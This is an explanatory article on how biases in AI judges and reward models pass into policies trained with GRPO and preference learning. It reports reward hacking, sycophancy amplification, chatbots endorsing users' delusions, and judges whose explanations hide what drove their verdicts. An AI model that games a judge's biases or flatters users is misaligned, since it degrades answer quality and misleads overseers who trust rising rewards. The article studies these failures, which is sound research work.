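# Does richer feedback from AI judges pass the judges' errors on to the models they train?

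## Outcome checks, model judges and the two kinds of error

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing answers.

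For mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from an outcome check, which tests the final result against ground truth. A program compares the answer with an answer key, or runs the submitted code against a test suite, and returns pass or fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making this method popular. A short story or advice to a worried patient has no answer key, so developers use either a judge, which is a second language model that reads the answer and scores it, or a reward model, which they train on people's preferences between answers to produce a score.

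Besides pass or fail, an AI judge can return a mark out of ten, a completed checklist or comments on every step. It also makes mistakes, some of them consistent, such as scoring long answers too high. Whether a model trained on the judge's feedback learns those mistakes, and whether more detailed feedback passes on more of them, depends first on how training uses a score.

### One training step

Much of the evidence comes from one training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). According to *OR Else* (2026), it first appeared with DeepSeekMath and was later used at larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion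 to the size of the advantage.

Take eight answers to one maths problem, three of them correct. An outcome check and a judge that marks out of ten might score them like this:

| Answer | Outcome check | Advantage | Judge's mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.625 | 9 | +3 |
| B | 1 | +0.625 | 8 | +2 |
| C | 1 | +0.625 | 8 | +2 |
| D | 0 | −0.375 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −0.375 | 5 | −1 |
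| F | 0 | −0.375 | 4 | −2 |
| G | 0 | −0.375 | 4 | −2 |
| H | 0 | −0.375 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 0.375 | | 6 | |

The outcome check penalizes D, which goes wrong only in its last line, as much as H, which is nonsense from the start. The judge gives them different marks.

The standard form of GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the three passing answers each get an advantage of about +1.29. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, roughly twice as large. A wrong answer gets the same boost if it is the only one the checker accepts. The textbook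 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect of the division as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness. It adds that dropping the division, the obvious fix, has a drawback too, because questions with only a few correct answers among many failures then count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so if answer A took a pointless detour on its way to the right result, the update reinforces the detour too. Only score differences within the group matter. A judge that gives every answer one mark too many changes nothing, because the average rises by the same amount. When all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a particular problem on tasks that are very easy or very hard.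 Graded marks help here because a judge may still score some failed attempts at a hard problem higher than others, while an outcome check gives all eight the same score.

### Six kinds of feedback, from narrow to wide

A rough way to compare kinds of feedback is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A signal with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and reaches that limit only if the values are equally likely.

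On average, a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.47 bits on a problem that the model already solves nine times in ten. The essay *bits per sample* contrasts pretraining, where every token supplies a signal, with reinforcement learning, where the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets one reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives some experimental support for the idea that a model needs few trainable weights to learn from so little information. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In the lab's reinforcement learning experiments, it matched full training even when few weights were added.

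A graded score with ten levels raises the limit to about 3.3 bits.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, so twelve criteria allow 4,096 patterns of verdicts and give up to 12 bits of information. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed training on rubrics in domains that have no single right answer and no automatic test of correctness.

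Step scores come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole. Marking twenty steps right or wrong gives up to 20 bits of feedback, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that step scores also reveal where a chain of reasoning starts to fail. GRPO can use these scores directly. In the variant described in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow it, so training adjusts tokens in different parts of one answer by different amounts.

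Token grades are denser still. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a stronger teacher model grades every token. Each grade compares the probabilities the two models gave the token, and is positive if the teacher's was higher and negative if it was lower. Training on these grades reduces the KL divergence between the models, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. The width of this signal grows with the length of the answer and has no simple upper bound. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, use one notation for outcome, step and token-level rewards. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, a step reward appears at the last token of each step, and a token-level reward appears at every token.

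Written critiques carry the most information of any kind of feedback and are the hardest to measure. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a cake competition. The taster likes the chocolate shavings and the ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down "4/5". From that score, the baker learns that the cake beat one rated 3, but not that it needed more cherries. A footnote adds that even a score at every step doesn't show the learner what went wrong or how to fix it. In the lab's own method, Feedback Descent, a language model reads the accumulated comments and rewrites the text being improved, and no weights change. To train a policy on a critique, someone has to convert it into a form that the update can use.

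### Where the width gets lost

That conversion can discard most of what the judge found, and rubrics show it best. The usual procedure adds the verdicts into one number before the policy sees anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is the criterion's weight (negative for behaviour to avoid), and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tried the alternative of showing the judge the whole list and letting it name a single score.

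With twelve criteria of equal weight, the sum can take only thirteen values. It therefore carries at most 3.7 bits, hardly more than a mark out of ten, although the judge produced up to 12 bits. Unequal weights let the total distinguish more patterns of verdicts. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that even if every pattern has a different total, the optimiser still receives only that total and no separate correction for each criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) addresses the same problem by replacing the fixed points with a statistical model borrowed from exam scoring. The model estimates an answer's quality from the pattern of verdicts, but it still outputs one number.

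Adding up points also means that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, which is central to the argument of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives three points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one point for each of eleven less important criteria. An answer that meets all eleven but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 11/14, or 0.79. An answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance and meets seven of the other criteria scores 10/14, or 0.71. GRPO will favour the first answer even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

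Some training methods pass more of the rubric's information to the policy. *CoCA* (2026) describes one in which a copy of the policy reads the rubric but the policy itself does not. The policy is then trained to match the copy's predictions for each next token. The same rubric can therefore reach the policy as one number per answer or as a target for every token, and a comparison of rubrics with outcome checks means little without knowing which was used.

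### More values per attempt, or more tasks

People who call feedback "dense" may be referring to its width or its coverage. Width is the number of values per attempt, which the bits measure, and coverage is the share of tasks on which anyone can give the feedback. Liu and colleagues list both among the limits of rule-based checkers, because these need problems with accessible answers and many of them report only at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

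Coverage and width can vary separately. A judge that reads essays and returns only "acceptable" or "not acceptable" has broad coverage but a width of 1 bit. A process reward model for school algebra is wide but adds no coverage, since algebra already has answer keys. The difference affects how far researchers can trust the evidence. When a judge adds width, an outcome check usually exists alongside it, and researchers can use that check to catch the judge's errors. When a judge adds coverage, there is no answer key, so a trusted score has to come from human raters or a stronger judge. For this reason alone, results on mathematics may not carry over to essays.

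### Random and systematic error

Any checker can accept a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). The rate of each error matters, but Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that the structure of the errors matters more.

An error is random if it is equally likely for all answers of the same true quality. For example, a grading server might lose one submission in twenty and record a fail. Some correct programs would get a zero, but the way a program is written would not affect its chance of being lost, so the policy would have no pattern to learn from these errors.

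An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as its length, its format or a particular word. Suppose that in the eight-answer example, D, which goes wrong in its last line, is also much longer than the rest, and the judge adds two marks for length. D's score rises from 6 to 8 and the average from 6 to 6.25. D's advantage therefore rises from 0 to +1.75, the same as that of the correct answers B and C, and every other answer's advantage falls by 0.25. One such step has little effect, but the judge will keep adding marks for length on later prompts, so the effects add up. A policy that raises its score this way without getting better at the task is reward hacking.

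Outcome checks also make systematic errors. A checker that compares strings may reject "1/2" when the key has "0.5", and a policy can learn to avoid this by writing decimals, which is fairly harmless. What counts as an error also depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is correct if the goal is right answers, but a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning.

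Random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic errors can redirect it.

### The case for targeted feedback

Some writers are hopeful about AI safety because training is precise. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in their essay "AI is easy to control" that it will be easy to instil human values in AI systems. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a much more pessimistic writer. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares predicts that AI will end up with goals other than the ones it was trained for, just as humans ended up with goals other than the one evolution selected for. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies that training adjusts every weight on every example, while evolution waits for lucky mutations,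 and that developers can reward whatever behaviour they like. On this view, finer feedback should give developers finer control over the model's goals.

How much the extra detail helps depends on what it is about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post that its author labels speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on one bit per attempt. It suggests that this bit concerns only success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern predicting incidental words. It also cites a comparison in which training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which supplies a signal on every token, works less well than rewarding it for success. A footnote sets aside the possibility that the reward itself is wrong.

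That possibility is the normal case when the judge is a model. The essay on selective breeding describes a version of it in chatbots that endorse the delusions of distressed users. It attributes this behavior to the training objective, because developers also train these models to be pleasant company. A judge that scores flattery or length too highly changes the objective in the same way, though no developer chose the change.

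## What theory predicts when a score mixes quality with bias

### One equation for a judge's score

Random and systematic error fit into one equation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the score that a judge gives to an answer $y$ as

$$r(y) = q(y) + B(y) + e$$

Here $q(y)$ is the answer's true quality, $B(y)$ is the judge's bias on that answer, and $e$ is noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on the answer. Averaging a hundred of the judge's grades for the same answer shrinks the noise to a tenth of its size but leaves $B(y)$ unchanged.

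GRPO subtracts the group's average, so training responds only to differences in $B$ between answers to the same prompt. Whether such a difference matters depends on its size relative to the difference in quality between those answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy can use either of two behaviours on a task, and one succeeds 5 percentage points more often. Training has to detect this gap of 0.05 from scores. With $n$ scores for each behaviour, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. A convenient benchmark is the $n$ at which the standard error equals the gap, where the better behaviour has the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

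A pass-or-fail check has a variance of 0.25 when about half the attempts succeed, so it needs 200 samples of each behaviour. A judge that marks between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and needs only 32. But suppose the judge also has a bias towards the worse behaviour:

| Signal | Bias towards the worse behaviour | Gap in expected score | Samples of each behaviour |
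|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 0 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Judge | 0 | 0.05 | 32 |
| Judge | 0.02 | 0.03 | 89 |
| Judge | 0.03 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Judge | 0.04 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Judge | 0.06 | −0.01 | wrong sign at any number |

A bias of 0.02 reduces the judge's advantage over the outcome check. At 0.03 the advantage is gone, although the judge still ranks the two behaviours correctly. At 0.06 the ranking reverses, and more data makes the error more likely. The judge puts the worse behaviour ahead 58 per cent of the time with 32 samples, 84 per cent with 800, and 98 per cent with 3,200.

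A judge ranks two responses in the wrong order when its bias toward the worse one exceeds the true gap in quality, so the same judge can be right about large gaps and wrong about small ones. Over a long training run, training corrects the policy's worst faults and the remaining gaps get smaller, so a bias that was harmless at the start can end up larger than all of them.

### When random error only slows learning

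For pass-or-fail checks, let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate, and assume that both are the same for every answer. A behaviour with true success rate $p$ then earns on average

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

When training compares two behaviours, the false positive rate $a$ cancels and the true gap between them is multiplied by $1-a-b$, known as Youden's $J$, where $b$ is the false negative rate. With 20 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so a true gap of 0.05 becomes 0.035. The gap keeps its sign as long as $J$ is positive. At $J = 0$ the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and below zero it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

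Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, the expected advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is $J/\sigma$. In their simplified model, where an answer is either good or bad, the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes over time as

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether the policy improves or deteriorates. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate": at $J = 0.5$ training needs roughly twice as many steps and heads for the same place.

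They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the test results at random. The untrained model solved about 13 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, the model trained on clean results solved 20.8 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent at $J = 0.7$, 13.4 per cent at $J = 0$ and 0.16 per cent at $J = -0.1$. The direction of learning matches the theory, but the claim about where training ends up remains untested because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, with the noisy ones still behind.

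Random false positives did more harm than random false negatives. At $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 per cent when trained with a checker that rejected 70 per cent of correct programs, and 14.6 per cent with one that accepted 70 per cent of wrong programs. The early phase of training explains this difference better than the result on long-run speed to which Rad and colleagues relate it. That result predicts faster convergence when there are no false negatives, which would favour the accepting checker. At a success rate of 13 per cent, the rejecting checker passes few programs, so $\sigma$ is about 0.19, compared with about 0.44 for the accepting checker. The policy therefore learns more than twice as fast from the rejecting checker, according to the equation above.

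Random error can also change the final error rate if training penalises KL divergence from the starting model, as many set-ups do. The policy then settles where any further gain in reward would be offset by a larger penalty. A noisier checker gives a smaller gain in reward for reducing errors, so the policy settles at a higher error rate however long training lasts.

### Where the derivation fails

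Everything above holds only if $a$ and $b$ are the same for all answers, a condition Gupta and Joshi place on their version of the formula.

Suppose instead that a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, 5 per cent of wrong answers in a plain style and 60 per cent of wrong answers in a confident style. The policy's plain answers are right half the time, and its confident answers 40 per cent of the time. A plain answer scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 on average, and a confident answer scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. Training will push the policy towards the confident style, and its accuracy will fall by ten points.

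An audit before training would find little wrong with the judge. If the policy initially writes 5 per cent of its answers in the confident style, the judge accepts only about 8 per cent of all wrong answers, and $J$ is about 0.82. Even after the policy has switched completely to the confident style, $J$ is still 0.3. It stays positive because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't measure the difference in how the judge treats the two styles, which causes the damage.

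Rad and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can introduce biases of this kind. Their experiments use random flips, and they leave judged tasks such as creative writing to future work.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

A more general rule covers errors that do depend on the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the usual objective of preference training, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(\beta r)$ and rescales, where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. For any behaviour $g$, the change in its frequency is then

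$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{0}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_0\big(g,\, \exp(\beta r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0[\exp(\beta r)]}$$

The subscript 0 refers to the starting model, and the covariance is taken over its answers to one prompt. When $\beta$ is small, the right-hand side is approximately $\beta\,\text{Cov}_0(g, r)$. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, this approximation equals $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where $p$ is now the share of answers that show it. So agreeing with the user becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, but only slightly if the starting model almost never agrees.

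Under strong optimization pressure, the average score is a poor guide to what training will favour, because $\exp(\beta r)$ gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 99 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1 per cent score 2. The agreeing answers average only 0.02, so training with a small $\beta$ reduces agreement. Once $\beta$ passes about 2.9, training increases agreement because the rare high scores outweigh the rest. A small set of answers that the judge badly overrates can therefore be harmless in a short training run but dominate in a longer one.

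Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the people whose preferences train the reward model. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create the gap, and it depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, not on how often that answer wins. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correcting answer 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, the agreeing answer wins more often overall. But the reward model learns to score correction higher on average, because the raters' strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs their weak preferences in the other nine.

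To see how common the gap is in practice, they took questions in which the user stated a wrong belief and generated, for each, 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

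The theory assumes unlimited preference data and a perfectly optimised policy, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Supervision by explicit rules or by models might avoid the biases of human raters, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. But their covariance formula holds for any fixed reward, so a judge that favours agreement would amplify sycophancy in the same way.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

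The formula for small $\beta$ applies at every stage of this idealised training, since each small increase in pressure starts from the current policy. Putting $r = q + B + e$ into it gives the rates at which average quality and average bias change:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\beta} = \text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q,B) \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[B]}{d\beta} = \text{Var}(B) + \text{Cov}(q,B)$$

The noise averages out because it doesn't depend on the answer. If bias and quality are uncorrelated, training raises both. For example, a policy trained by a judge that favors long answers picks up that bias and writes longer answers, but its answers also get better.

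Quality falls only when the judge's bias favours worse answers strongly enough to outweigh the spread in quality. Suppose that early in training the policy's answers vary a lot in quality, with Var(q) = 0.04, Var(B) = 0.03 and Cov(q,B) = −0.01. Quality then rises at a rate of 0.03. Later, the policy has learned most of what it can and Var(q) has dropped to 0.005, with the other two values unchanged. Quality now falls at a rate of 0.005 while bias rises at a rate of 0.02. The judge's average score rises in both phases because its rate of change is the variance of $q + B$, which is never negative. We therefore can't tell from a rising training reward whether quality is rising or falling.

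Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as the second phase, in which average bias rises while average quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves that rise and then fall in this way in language models trained on learned reward models.

### How strict a definition of a safe proxy should be

A proxy is a score that stands in for the true goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy can never do harm. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

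In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because no change in which rooms get cleaned raises the proxy score while lowering the owner's total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

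The condition is much harder to meet when policies choose at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Ranking individual answers correctly isn't enough. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a judge scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. One policy always gives the middle answer, and another gives the best or the worst with equal probability. The first policy has the higher average quality, 0.6 to 0.5, but the judge gives the second the higher average score, 0.5 to 0.4.

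A judge with only random error passes this test when $J$ is positive, because the expected reward is then $J$ times the true reward, plus a constant. This preserves the ranking of all policies. Nearly every judge with a systematic error fails. The definition is therefore a weak guide to practice, and Skalse and colleagues accept that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They prove that some imperfect proxies are safe if the set of possible policies is finite, and conclude that developers have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

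*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In the 2024 paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as the cars behave like human drivers. A policy that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

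Their main theorem limits how much can go wrong:

$$\frac{\Delta q}{\sigma_q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta r$ are the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and $\rho$ is their correlation there. The term $\chi^2$ is a measure of distance that grows quickly when the new policy favours answers that the base policy rarely gave. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the policy had to move as far as $\chi^2 = 4$ for the same gain, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

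In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training lowered the score to 9.16 with no penalty for moving away from the base policy, but raised it to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and to 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty. The small model's errors were the same in every run, so the damage came from how far the policy moved into answers where those errors were large. The larger model is also imperfect, and they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

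### A condition under which dense reward is safe

There is one well-known way to add dense feedback without changing which policy is best, even if the feedback is wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called it potential-based shaping. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number that estimates how promising a situation $s$ is. For a language model, $s$ would be the text written so far. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

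$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, which is 1 if there is no discount. The policy earns the change in the estimate, never the estimate itself. Suppose a judge rates a solution 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after its three steps. Each step earns 0.3, and finishing costs 0.9, because the potential has to be zero at the end. The total is 0. A bad solution that the judge wrongly rates 0.9 from the first step earns 0.9 at once and loses it at the end, so its total is also 0. The feedback changes when the reward arrives and leaves the total alone. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds however inaccurate the potential is, so long as it is zero in every final state.

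Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Without further knowledge of the task, any other added reward may change the best policy. One example is adding the judge's rating to the reward at every step. The three-step solution would then receive a total of 1.8, while a solution padded to ten steps rated 0.3 each would receive 3.0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts and delayed endings.

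Judge scores don't generally meet the condition that the potential be zero at the end, because a judge usually scores the finished answer. For example, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines a shaping reward from a model that scores reasoning, then sums it over the whole answer for GRPO. The intermediate ratings cancel, leaving only the score of the complete answer. The paper presents this as preserving the best policy, but the sum differs between answers, which the condition rules out. If the potential did end at zero, every answer to a prompt would receive the same total, and the judge would have no effect on GRPO with one advantage per answer.

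Shaping can help if training assigns credit to each token separately. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards from a token onward add up to the negative of the potential just before it. The token's credit is therefore the final outcome minus the outcome the judge predicted at that point, and nothing the policy writes afterwards can change that prediction. Subtracting it makes the credit less noisy if the judge is good and noisier if the judge is bad.

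Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in a trial answer's correctness from before a tool call to after it, which has the right form with $\gamma = 1$. But it calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO normalises the rewards across a group. Papers also disagree somewhat about judges that change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping the potential fixed and cautions that the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. The paper on vision-language guidance cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the potential can change. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* adds that such proofs require a specific structure and don't justify arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

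### Width, or how the bias varies

These formulas contain the variance of the bias across the policy's answers, the bias's covariance with quality, and how far training moves the policy, but not the number of bits in the feedback.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to narrow signals. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis holds that human goals have many dimensions and a reward has few, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and strong optimisation finds whichever is easier to produce. If this is right, richer feedback should reduce hacking. The score equation also covers this case. If developers care about the reasoning as well as the result, a check of the outcome alone overrates a lucky guess but not a real proof, so its bias varies between answers even though it returns a single bit.

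How much scoring more criteria reduces the variation in a judge's bias depends on how independent its errors on those criteria are. Suppose a rubric has twelve equally weighted criteria, and the judge's bias on each one varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the biases on different criteria are unrelated, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the rubric is safer than a single score with the same error as one criterion. If the biases all come from one source, such as a liking for confident prose, their average still has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the rubric gives the policy more detailed feedback without reducing the bias.

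Width also makes the policy learn faster from the judge. In the worked example, graded marks had less noise, so training needed 32 samples instead of 200 to find a true gap. The lower noise helps the policy find a bias just as quickly. In theory, then, harm depends on how the bias varies across the answers the policy can produce, and width matters only through its effect on that variation and on the noise. An audit of the starting model's answers measures only part of the variation, because training moves the policy towards answers that the starting model rarely writes.

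## Biases measured in judges, reward models and answer checkers

Auditors can estimate how much a judge's bias varies between answers by showing the judge pairs of answers that differ in one feature. This doesn't require training a policy.

Such pairs are hard to make because a language model that lengthens an answer also smooths its prose, and the judge may respond to the smoothing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by rewriting every answer twice, first to add a feature such as padding or jargon, and then to remove it. The judge compared only the two rewrites, so both answers it saw had the side effects of rewriting.

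A preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error, because people may like it too. Three people therefore compared each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was the reference. Across length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, four open reward models disagreed with that vote in 39.4 per cent of cases on average. Random guessing would disagree in half of cases, and the reward models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness.

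Judges that compare two answers side by side may also favour an answer because of its position, which auditors test by swapping the order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on judges from four open model families, and 55.4 per cent of verdicts reversed. Random error can't produce that figure, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ whatever the order, two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no effect of order in five other judges, most of them newer, but it used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can declare a tie.

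Reading a judge's explanations cannot replace these tests. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that labelled answers with dates and author types. On one dataset, the labels "2025" and "1950" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent in favour of the recent date. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations and instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

### Length

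In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared how GPT-4 and people chose between pairs of conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they chose the longer conversation and often disagreed when they chose the shorter one. The bias score, which compares agreement in the two cases, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5.

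Reward models can also learn to favour longer answers from human preferences. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model on top of Qwen2.5-7B. It agreed with people 80.7 per cent of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 56.9 per cent when they had chosen the shorter. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9 and 47.6 per cent. This bias is hard to see in overall accuracy. A version of the Qwen model trained to ignore length was almost nine points more accurate on the shorter choices, yet its overall accuracy was 69.8 per cent against the original's 70.1. The reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or dipped, so the push towards longer answers depends on how long the policy's answers already are.

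Developers have since curated their training data to remove this bias, and some reward models now err in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem they took a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). They then measured how often the model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

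| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa can't tell correct answers from wrong ones of the same length, and does well only when the correct answer is longer. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer is padded. Padding is a fault, so a somewhat lower score is reasonable, but the AllenAI model scores a padded correct answer below a wrong one 44 per cent of the time. This shift from favouring longer answers to penalising them may be specific to such tests. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards still rose with length (rank correlation 0.27), though longer answers there may be better.

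Chat models used as judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. Soumik gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge would declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. These scores contradict the paper's summary claim that all five prefer concise answers. Claude's score is a margin of six pairs in fifty, which chance could produce, so the evidence for a bias toward shorter answers is better for reward models than for chat judges. None of these audits covers a judge released in 2026.

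### A judge's own family

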